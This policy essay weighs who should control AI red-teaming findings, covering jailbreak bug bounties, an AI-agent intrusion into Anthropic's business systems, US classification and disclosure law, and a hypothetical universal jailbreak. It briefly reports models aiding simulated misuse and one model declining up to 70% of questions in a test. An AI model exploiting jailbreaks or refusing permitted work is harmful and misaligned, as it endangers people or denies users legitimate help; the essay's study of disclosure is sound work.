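**The research-agreement statute** gives the widest protection. Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies, under which both sides contribute staff, equipment or knowledge. The statute treats two kinds of information differently:

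- The agency must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. This duty has no time limit.
- The agency may protect information that the joint research itself produces for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had the company supplied it. The protection covers requests under FOIA too.

The second provision matters more for red teaming. Scores and attack methods that government staff produce would not ordinarily be the lab's trade secrets, but under a CRADA an agency could agree to treat them much like trade secrets. Five years is longer than most models stay on the market. But the agency makes the decision, so the lab gets secrecy under the statute only if the agency agrees to it.

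There is no public evidence that CAISI's testing agreements use this statute. Officials call them memoranda of understanding, as Axios reported of the 2026 versions, but a memorandum can accompany a CRADA or borrow its terms. NIST said in 2024 that evaluations would involve "deep collaboration and exploratory research", which suggests joint research. NIST is also familiar with CRADAs, having required one from members of the consortium it set up around its AI safety institute, but neither announcement of the testing agreements mentions one. If the agreements are only memoranda, the Trade Secrets Act still protects the labs' own secrets, but the government's scores and attack methods have much less protection.

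### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is the purest form of lab control, because the lab sets all the rules and often pays the finder to keep the flaw confidential as well as to report it. The terms vary considerably, even within one company.

OpenAI pays most for conventional security flaws. Before bonuses, an ordinary critical flaw in a core product earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty covers failures such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, which the finder must be able to reproduce at least half the time. Its top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn. When it launched the program, OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks and referred researchers to its private campaigns.

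OpenAI's private campaign for biology began as a contest. In April, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms this agreement also covered losing entries, so a researcher who came second could receive no money and still be barred from describing what they had found.

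Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for new universal jailbreaks against safeguards it had not yet released, and raised the maximum to $25,000 for a similar exercise in 2025. It takes conventional security reports through a programme on HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. In May 2026 it closed its separate disclosure programme and directed people to the HackerOne one (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. This is a sensible way to deter time-wasters, but finders have to hand over a working attack before learning whether they will be paid.

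| Programme | Top reward | Who can enter | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers | Details after a fix, on a date agreed with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety flaws other than jailbreaks | $7,500 | Anyone may apply | The launch announcement sets no rule |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Nothing covered by the non-disclosure agreement |
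| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | $25,000 in 2025 | Earlier participants and selected newcomers | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |

OpenAI pays more for security flaws than for biological jailbreaks, yet people who find security flaws can eventually publish them and people who find biological jailbreaks can't. Payment therefore doesn't explain the extra secrecy, which must rest on the danger of the material. That danger is a reasonable basis for withholding a method of extracting weapons advice, but a poor reason to hide how many people succeeded or how long a fix took.

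OpenAI has also changed its rules for disclosing security flaws. In 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported, people who found flaws had to keep them confidential until OpenAI authorized release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI promises to work out a release date with the finder once a fix or "sufficient mitigation" exists, but there is no set time limit.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other developers' commercial and open-source software. OpenAI says it leaves the timeline open by default, to give developers room, but reserves the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so. The researchers in its biology programme have no such right. If a finder can sometimes judge the public interest better than the maker, that should also be true when OpenAI is the maker.

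### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic and the security firm Cathedral disagreed about the rules after Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Former staff of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Its agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary's (2026) description of Cathedral's draft report in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*.

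Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. According to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), Anthropic told the *Washington Post* that Cathedral had reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, after days of failing to break Anthropic's own software. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story from 凤凰网, adds Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty's rules, and had not given a full account of what it did inside the systems.

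Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. It said it had reported the flaws through the programme earlier in the month, told the software suppliers, and left the suppliers' names out of its draft for security reasons. It thought the findings exposed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网, he judged that the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

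Both parties had an interest in their own version of events. Anthropic had written the rules it accused Cathedral of breaking, and it was the company that stood to be embarrassed. Cathedral sells security tools to government and business, so an alarming report also advertises its products. Anthropic's systems presumably recorded what the agents did, and a neutral reviewer could have used those records to check the charge of incomplete disclosure. Chowdhary notes that nobody independent had established whether either account was true.

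The episode concerned office software, so it is only indirect evidence about flaws in models. It gives lab control some support, because Anthropic closed the security hole and informed federal officials itself. But the public heard about the intrusion because a draft of the finder's report reached a newspaper. A week later OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences, so at least one lab did not consider the firm too unruly to work with.

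### What labs share by choice

If labs control the findings, everyone else's safety depends on what the labs choose to share. They have one standing channel for sharing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in advanced models, threats to them, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. Competitors who exchange commercial information risk breaking competition law, so a written agreement limited to safety is useful.

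The Forum's public description includes no deadline for reporting a flaw and no penalty for withholding one. Outsiders can't see what members share, so they can't tell whether members share a universal jailbreak within hours or not at all. The agreement also didn't cover companies outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese developers.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual outer safeguards switched off, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 model, and that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in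 a test of whether models invent facts.

This exchange is the best evidence that labs can publish unwelcome results without a law requiring it, since each company let its closest rival criticize it by name. But the conditions were favourable. The models were already on sale, so neither report could spoil a launch, and each company held results about the other, which gave both a reason to be fair. A government institute or a lone researcher has nothing similar to offer a lab.

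Labs can also loosen their terms under pressure. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave around 50 large organizations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. It at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential, but later softened this requirement. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic said the participants had asked for confidentiality. Critics objected that smaller organizations would remain exposed to flaws the large ones knew about. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

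Anthropic then let participants share their findings with other companies, government agencies, software maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic's statement that it wanted key information to spread "for maximum defensive impact". These were flaws in other companies' software, though, so Anthropic gave up little by allowing this. It has not given the same freedom to people who jailbreak Claude.

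### Flaws that a lab leaves open

The main objection to lab control is that a lab can hide flaws it does not fix. If the lab alone decides when to publish, and publication has to wait for a repair, it can put off embarrassment by delaying the repair. Even if it fixes the flaw, it may never tell users they were exposed. TechTarget made this complaint about OpenAI's first bounty, noting that non-disclosure agreements let companies patch flaws silently and deprive researchers of credit.

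A case from November 2026 gives the objection weak support. The security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the five flaws the firm had named publicly all had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have led to the repairs, or the firm may have named those five because their fixes were ready. The flaws were also in software that various companies had built on the standard, so the case is weak evidence about how a lab treats a jailbreak of its own model.

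The labs' best reply is that hiding a flaw is risky for them. A lab can hide a flaw from the public but not from attackers, who can test the same model. If an attacker uses the flaw to cause serious harm, the lab will have to explain to courts and customers why it knew about the flaw, as its own files will show, and didn't fix it. A lab that expects to last therefore has good reason to fix serious flaws quickly, even if no one is watching. Supporters add that labs would invite fewer testers if they lost control of the results.

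The reply is fairly convincing for a flaw that could lead to a disaster traceable to one model. It is less convincing when the harm is diffuse, when the repair would delay a launch, or when the people at risk are a rival's customers. It also depends on the lab judging severity correctly, which outsiders can't check if the lab keeps the finding private. A lab could meet part of the objection and still control its findings by publishing how many serious reports it had received and how long each stayed open, since those figures would not reveal any attack.

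### The invented case under lab control

In the invented case, a government tester finds a universal jailbreak twenty days before a model's release. Applying the rule strictly to that case has the following results.

| Day | Who knows about the flaw | What the lab decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The institute and the lab | Whether to warn the two rivals, and whether to delay the release |
| 20 | The same two, plus the rivals if the lab warned them | Whether its release documents mention an open flaw |
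| 35 | The same, plus anyone the lab chooses to tell about the repair | Whether 8 harmful answers in 100 count as fixed, and whether the institute may check |
| 50 | The independent group as well | Whether to offer the group a reward for its silence |

On day 0 the lab has a good claim to keep its own safeguards secret, because the tester saw them in confidence, but a poor claim to control the other findings. The tester learned that the attack works on two other models by trying it on products anyone can use, and a competitor's weakness is not the lab's trade secret. Strict lab control would still make the institute wait for permission to warn those competitors. If they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the lab could warn them the same day, though it would have to admit that its own unreleased model had failed.

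The lab's control over the findings is hardest to defend on day 20, when it is selling a product with a serious unfixed flaw and is the only party allowed to mention it. The lab can fairly answer that an announcement would send people looking for the jailbreak. That is a reason to withhold the method, and perhaps also to postpone the release.

By day 35, harmful answers have fallen from 70 to 8, and the lab would like to publish that result. It may do so without letting the institute test the model on a hundred new questions. If the two had signed a research agreement under the 1986 statute, the institute could also have promised to withhold its own scores for up to five years.

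The independent group that finds the flaw on day 50 has agreed only to the lab's terms of service. If it enters the bounty programme, it may be paid but will probably have to stay silent. If it declines, the lab can close its accounts and ask it to wait, but trade-secret law gives the lab little help. The group could then publish the next morning, while the institute that found the same flaw fifty days earlier would still need the lab's permission.

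## The case for the government controlling the findings

Under strict lab control, the government tester in the invented case would need one company's permission to warn two others. People who favour government control would give that decision to the state. Findings would go first to the responsible agency, whose officials would decide who else may see them, when the lab may discuss them and whether the public learns of them.

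Some findings amount to instructions for a weapon or for an attack on a power grid, and governments restricted such information long before language models existed. A missile manufacturer, for example, can't sell its drawings freely. Supporters of state control think a reliable way of getting weapons advice from a chatbot should be controlled just as strictly.

Supporters of government control also argue that only the state knows enough to judge these findings. Suppose a model describes a step in building a nuclear weapon. The lab's engineers can look for the step in textbooks, but if it isn't there, they need a government weapons designer to tell them whether it is a real secret or something the model made up. Without that help, the lab might dismiss an answer that matters or spend months suppressing nonsense.

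The state can also warn more people. A lab mostly knows about its own models, while a government that tests several labs' models can notice that one attack works on all of them and tell every lab the same day. It can also alert hospitals, banks and allied governments, while the labs' own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, reaches only its members. The government can also prosecute people who use the attack.

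The arguments from danger and secret knowledge probably apply to a minority of findings, since nobody needs a security clearance to judge whether a chatbot flatters its users or leaks credit-card numbers. The argument about warnings is a good reason to tell officials about a serious flaw quickly, but a duty to report it to them would achieve that without letting them keep it from everyone else.

### Classification

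In the United States, the government's main tool for controlling findings is classification, the formal decision that information is a national-security secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. An authorized official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. Classification normally lasts ten years unless the official can set an earlier end date.

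An attack that government staff develop while testing a model could easily meet these conditions, but a jailbreak that a member of the public finds at home could not, because the government neither produced it nor controls it.

Once officials classify a finding, only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it, and only on approved systems. This can hinder the repair, because the engineers who would write the fix may have no clearance, and foreign nationals generally can't get one. A lab's managers could then know that a safeguard has failed but be unable to tell their own safeguards team how it failed.

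### Nuclear information and the Anthropic case

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using the weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret until the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government reads the Act as covering information worked out by private citizens as well as by civil servants.

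The courts have never settled how far that reading goes. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the principle.

Under the doctrine, if a chatbot produced a correct, unpublished detail of a bomb design, the transcript might be Restricted Data on the lab's own servers without anyone at the lab knowing. An official couldn't confirm the detail to the lab without giving away the secret. So for findings like this, the lab needs a government partner with its own testers.

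Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the NNSA had drawn up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because Anthropic would not give the agency its users' conversations, the two tested the classifier on a few hundred artificial ones. It caught about 95% of the weapons questions and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

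Anthropic deployed the classifier on real traffic and offered the approach to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. The deployed classifier made some mistakes that had not appeared in the artificial test, such as flagging conversations about news from the Middle East.

This is good evidence that the state's knowledge was necessary, because Anthropic's staff could not have written the list themselves. It is weaker evidence that the state should control everything, since Anthropic kept its users' data, ran the classifier and wrote the public account, while the NNSA kept the dangerous findings about what Claude had got right about bombs. Outsiders can't check whether the 5% of questions the classifier missed were trivial or the ones that mattered most.

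### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

Governments also find flaws they want to use. An intelligence agency can use an unrepaired flaw in a popular phone to read a terrorist's messages, but any criminal who discovers the same flaw can use it too. The US government weighs such conflicts in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.

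When an agency learns of an undisclosed flaw, it notifies a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends either telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, an interagency board decides. It considers how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for spying or police work, and how exposure of the secret would affect relations with companies and allies. After a decision to disclose, the maker should normally hear within seven business days. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

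The charter calls disclosure the right choice in the vast majority of cases. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many others it was still keeping secret, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it disclosed most of the flaws it knew about.

The process fits AI models awkwardly. The charter excludes some cases where a person merely misuses a product's features, and someone could describe a jailbreak that way. It also lets agreements with companies, including non-disclosure agreements, limit what the government may reveal. A lab could therefore use its testing contract with the government to keep a finding out of the usual process. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a similar process in 2018, and neither country's document mentions AI models.

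China gives the state a much stronger claim. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that makes software, hardware or network equipment must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules only encourage independent researchers to report to the ministry, but they generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists. Researchers also may not share an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

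Later in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on a huge number of servers. The engineer first told the American foundation that maintains the software, which most security researchers would call good practice. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

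Supporters of the Chinese rule can say that the ministry learns of every serious flaw early and can warn the operators of power stations and banks. But it often learns of flaws before a fix exists, and a state that collects unrepaired flaws to warn people can also use them in attacks. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably helping Chinese state hackers obtain such flaws. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system passes reports to bodies that include an arm of China's main intelligence service.

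### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the current American arrangement on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the order, which does four things that affect findings:

- It creates a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the NSA then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
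- It asks for a voluntary framework under which a lab gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab releases it to "other trusted partners".
- It makes that access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements.
- It tells agencies to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The 30 days come before release to selected partners, such as critical infrastructure companies, not directly before public release. The length was a compromise. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks secured the shorter window and the voluntary terms, while others in the administration wanted mandatory testing.

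The nondisclosure terms mainly protect the labs. Jenner & Block, a law firm that advises companies, wrote in *New AI Executive Order* that these protections will be critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. A lab can therefore accept government control partly because it expects the government to keep its secrets.

The words "as appropriate" give the agencies wide discretion over the assessments. Senator Budd took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides what to share, but the text puts the benchmarking process under the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA together, and names nobody to settle disagreements. The order sets no deadline for telling a lab what officials have found in its model, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a finding, even in summary or after a repair. A lab or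 a citizen can't use the order to compel disclosure in court, because under its last section it creates no enforceable rights.

The order's benchmarks cover only cyber skills, so it has no equivalent process for biological weapons or for a model that deceives its users. It also does not mention jailbreaks, transcripts or attack methods. If officials found a universal jailbreak during their 30 days, the nondisclosure terms would probably cover it, but those terms are not public.

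The framework is secret, but sources briefed on it told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It leaves out open models, although the leading open model did far worse than the best closed models in Scale AI's test.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) uses the same reporting to describe the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would examine the model in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the lab's employees would have restricted access during the 30 days. If that is accurate, it would make joint work harder, because a lab can't repeat UK AISI and OpenAI's near-weekly rounds of attack and repair when its engineers have restricted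 access.

The framework is voluntary, so the government controls only the findings that labs let it make. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" can't regulate such an important technology. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports concern that firms that weren't at the meeting would not join because they knew too little about the framework.

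However, a lab may not feel entirely free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Protect Democracy, the department relied on an export-control power it had never used before to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

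### GOLD EAGLE

The order also told the Treasury to work with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) run it.

AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can sort them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same problem. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how GOLD EAGLE handles these reports. It checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University where CISA and software makers coordinate repairs. It also ranks the flaws, so that a hospital with two security staff knows which patch to install first.

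GOLD EAGLE cannot order repairs. CISA describes it as a supplement to existing private and community efforts, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in ranking patches.

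GOLD EAGLE illustrates the argument about warnings, because a central body can see that five companies have found the same flaw and warn thousands of operators. But it covers flaws that AI has found in ordinary software, not flaws in the AI itself, such as jailbreaks. Nothing in the launch statement or the order suggests that GOLD EAGLE would pass a universal jailbreak from one lab to another. The government could presumably extend it to do so, which would fill the largest gap in the labs' own arrangements.

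Companies that report flaws want assurance that nobody will sue them for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits, competition law and regulators when they share information about threats. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official said that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the law until 11 December, and Protect Democracy expected the House to agree. Funding for the clearinghouse is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any in its 2027 budget.

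A store of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. When GOLD EAGLE launched, the administration had not explained how it would protect the data or which agency would run daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that banking regulators faced questions in Congress on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. There is no sign that the breach affected GOLD EAGLE, but the order told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse.

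### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has been trying to obtain the rules under FOIA. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for an index justifying anything the agencies held back, and an estimate of how much of each partly secret document they could not release. The group sued on 1 September, asking the court to order production by the end of the month.

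In its complaint, Protect Democracy did not ask for classified benchmarks or test results. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, that courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and that a company left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group added that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before and had not earned blind trust. It also said that delay would make the records useless, since labs release new models every few weeks or months.

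In September the two sides agreed in a joint filing to narrow the request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms the government had given AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on an AI news blog, reports that the office found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The Information also reported the refusal.

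| What the government withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

FOIA's Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. But in August a White House official, explaining why the framework would stay private, acknowledged that it was unclassified and said this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it "to everyone". The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document afterwards. The 2009 order allows classification after a FOIA request only document by document and under the direction of a senior official.

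Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. Here the government relied on the 2015 information-sharing law, which shields the threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. That law less clearly covers a framework that the government wrote itself.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government said it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national-security purposes. This is probably its best argument, because companies usually keep such lists private.

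Exemption 5 covers internal government communications, including advice to the president and discussions before a decision. It fits a draft order well but the framework less well, because the framework was a finished document that officials had gone over with companies outside the government.

The draft order is also the only record the government cited for its legal authority, so the public still has no statement of the legal basis for either programme. The index listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, but the search may have missed them, or there may be no written terms. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

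The government might have to release the framework and still be able to keep its test results secret. A classified assessment of a model would fit Exemption 1 much better than the framework does, and a lab's description of its own safeguards would fit Exemption 4. Delay would protect much of the rest, because a lab may have replaced a model by the time the government answers a request about it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

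### Objections to state control

Officials classify too much because releasing a real secret can end their career or send them to prison, while classifying a harmless page usually has no consequences for them. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but people without a clearance can't tell when officials have broken this rule.

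Supporters answer that a government can share a useful conclusion while keeping the dangerous method behind it secret. The NNSA kept its bomb knowledge secret and still produced a list that Anthropic could use, and UK AISI has published critical reports on named models. Whether a government does this depends on policy, which can change quickly. In June, the White House reportedly halted CAISI's public reports.

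The worry that a government will hoard findings has a well-known precedent. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and, according to press reports, used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. It told the company only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

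An intelligence agency has little need for a jailbreak that only makes an American chatbot answer forbidden questions, because it can ask the lab for a version without safeguards. It would value a flaw that lets an attacker act as the user, like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, particularly if foreign officials used the product. It would also value flaws in Chinese models. The NSA, which has a leading role in the new scheme, also breaks into foreign systems as part of its job. CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaw to OpenAI, but nothing in Executive Order 14409 would oblige another agency to do the same.

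The hardest objection to answer is that the public can't check any of this. Supporters of state control point out that congressional committees, inspectors general and judges can read classified files in private, but they can do so only if they know what to ask for, and few have staff who can evaluate an attack on a language model. Protect Democracy compares the government's silence with the prompt public reports on the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that researchers now working on that kind of failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it. Officials may also have reasons to go easy on a lab whose models their departments use, or to be hard on one that has refused them something.

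As with the labs, a regular public count would answer part of this objection. An agency could also publish how many flaws it had passed to the labs and how many it had decided to keep. The missing figure in the 2023 report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process suggests that agencies would resist publishing the number they keep.

### The invented case under government control

On day 0 the institute has a universal jailbreak that works on three companies' models. Because the government controls the findings, the institute doesn't need the first lab's permission and can warn both rivals that afternoon. This is the clearest advantage over lab control, provided officials choose to give the warning. If they classify the method, a rival with cleared staff can start on a fix, but one without them may learn only that a problem exists. If one of the rivals is Chinese, officials may prefer to say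 nothing.

The lab can release the model on day 20, because twenty days of access falls within the framework's "up to 30" and a voluntary scheme can't stop the launch. The events of June suggest, though, that an alarmed government might find another way to stop it. Buyers still don't learn that the model has a serious unfixed flaw, because the government withholds this from them, as the lab would have if it controlled the findings.

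By day 35, government control has an advantage because the institute kept the attack and its hundred questions. It can test the repaired model on fresh questions, and its specialists can judge whether the eight remaining answers would help anyone build a weapon. A lab acting alone could do neither as well. But if the specialists conclude that one of the eight answers is dangerous, the reason may be too secret to explain to the engineers who have to block it.

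The independent group that finds the flaw on day 50 owes the government nothing. Officials generally can't classify what private people discover for themselves, so in the United States the group could publish its method right away. But if its transcripts contained a correct detail of a nuclear weapon, they might be Restricted Data, and publishing them could be a crime. The group couldn't tell whether it was free to publish without first showing the transcripts to the government.

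## The case for letting the finder publish after a deadline

In the invented case, the independent group that finds the jailbreak on day 50 has promised nothing to the lab or the government. Under a well-established custom in computer security, a finder in that position tells the maker first, stays silent for a fixed period, and then may publish whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. People who favour finder control want AI labs to accept the same custom. The strongest version of their view would extend it to government testers and contractors.

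The main argument for a deadline is that it gives the maker an incentive to fix the flaw. A maker that learns of a flaw in private has to pay for the repair, while its customers carry most of the risk if it does nothing. If the lab controls publication, it can also prolong the secrecy by delaying the fix. A fixed date prevents this, because customers, journalists and attackers will all hear about the flaw that day. Ideally the fix is ready before then, but if it isn't, customers at least learn that they should keep the product away from sensitive work.

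A recent complaint shows what a lab can do when it faces no deadline. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a security researcher told Anthropic about two ways past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher tried one of them again, found that the same prompts still worked, and got no answer to further reports. This is only the researcher's side, and a fix can work in one version of a model and fail in the next. But if the researcher had stayed silent, nobody outside Anthropic could have questioned its claim that both problems were resolved.

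### How coordinated disclosure works

The custom's full name is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. An ordinary case has six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, with enough detail to reproduce it and usually a planned publication date.
2. The maker acknowledges the report. In its bug-bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic promises to do so within three business days.
3. The maker triages the report, which means reproducing the flaw and deciding how serious and how urgent it is.
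4. The maker writes a fix, or a workaround if a full fix will take too long.
5. The maker or a cataloguing body gives the flaw an identifier, normally a CVE number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about.
6. The maker and the finder publish, ideally on the same day, and the notice credits the finder.

A jailbreak is harder to triage than most software flaws because its severity depends partly on what other models will do. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

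Some makers never reply. The finder can then publish after giving notice or ask a coordinator for help, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC is the best-known coordinator and runs the VINCE platform that GOLD EAGLE uses. CERT/CC checks a report, decides whether to take the case, and contacts the maker itself.

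A coordinator is most useful when one flaw affects several makers. The finder may not know who they all are, and the first maker to publish a fix can expose the other makers' customers. The coordinator tells every maker about the flaw and tries to get them to agree on one publication date. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats multiparty cases separately, including those in which several people find the same flaw.

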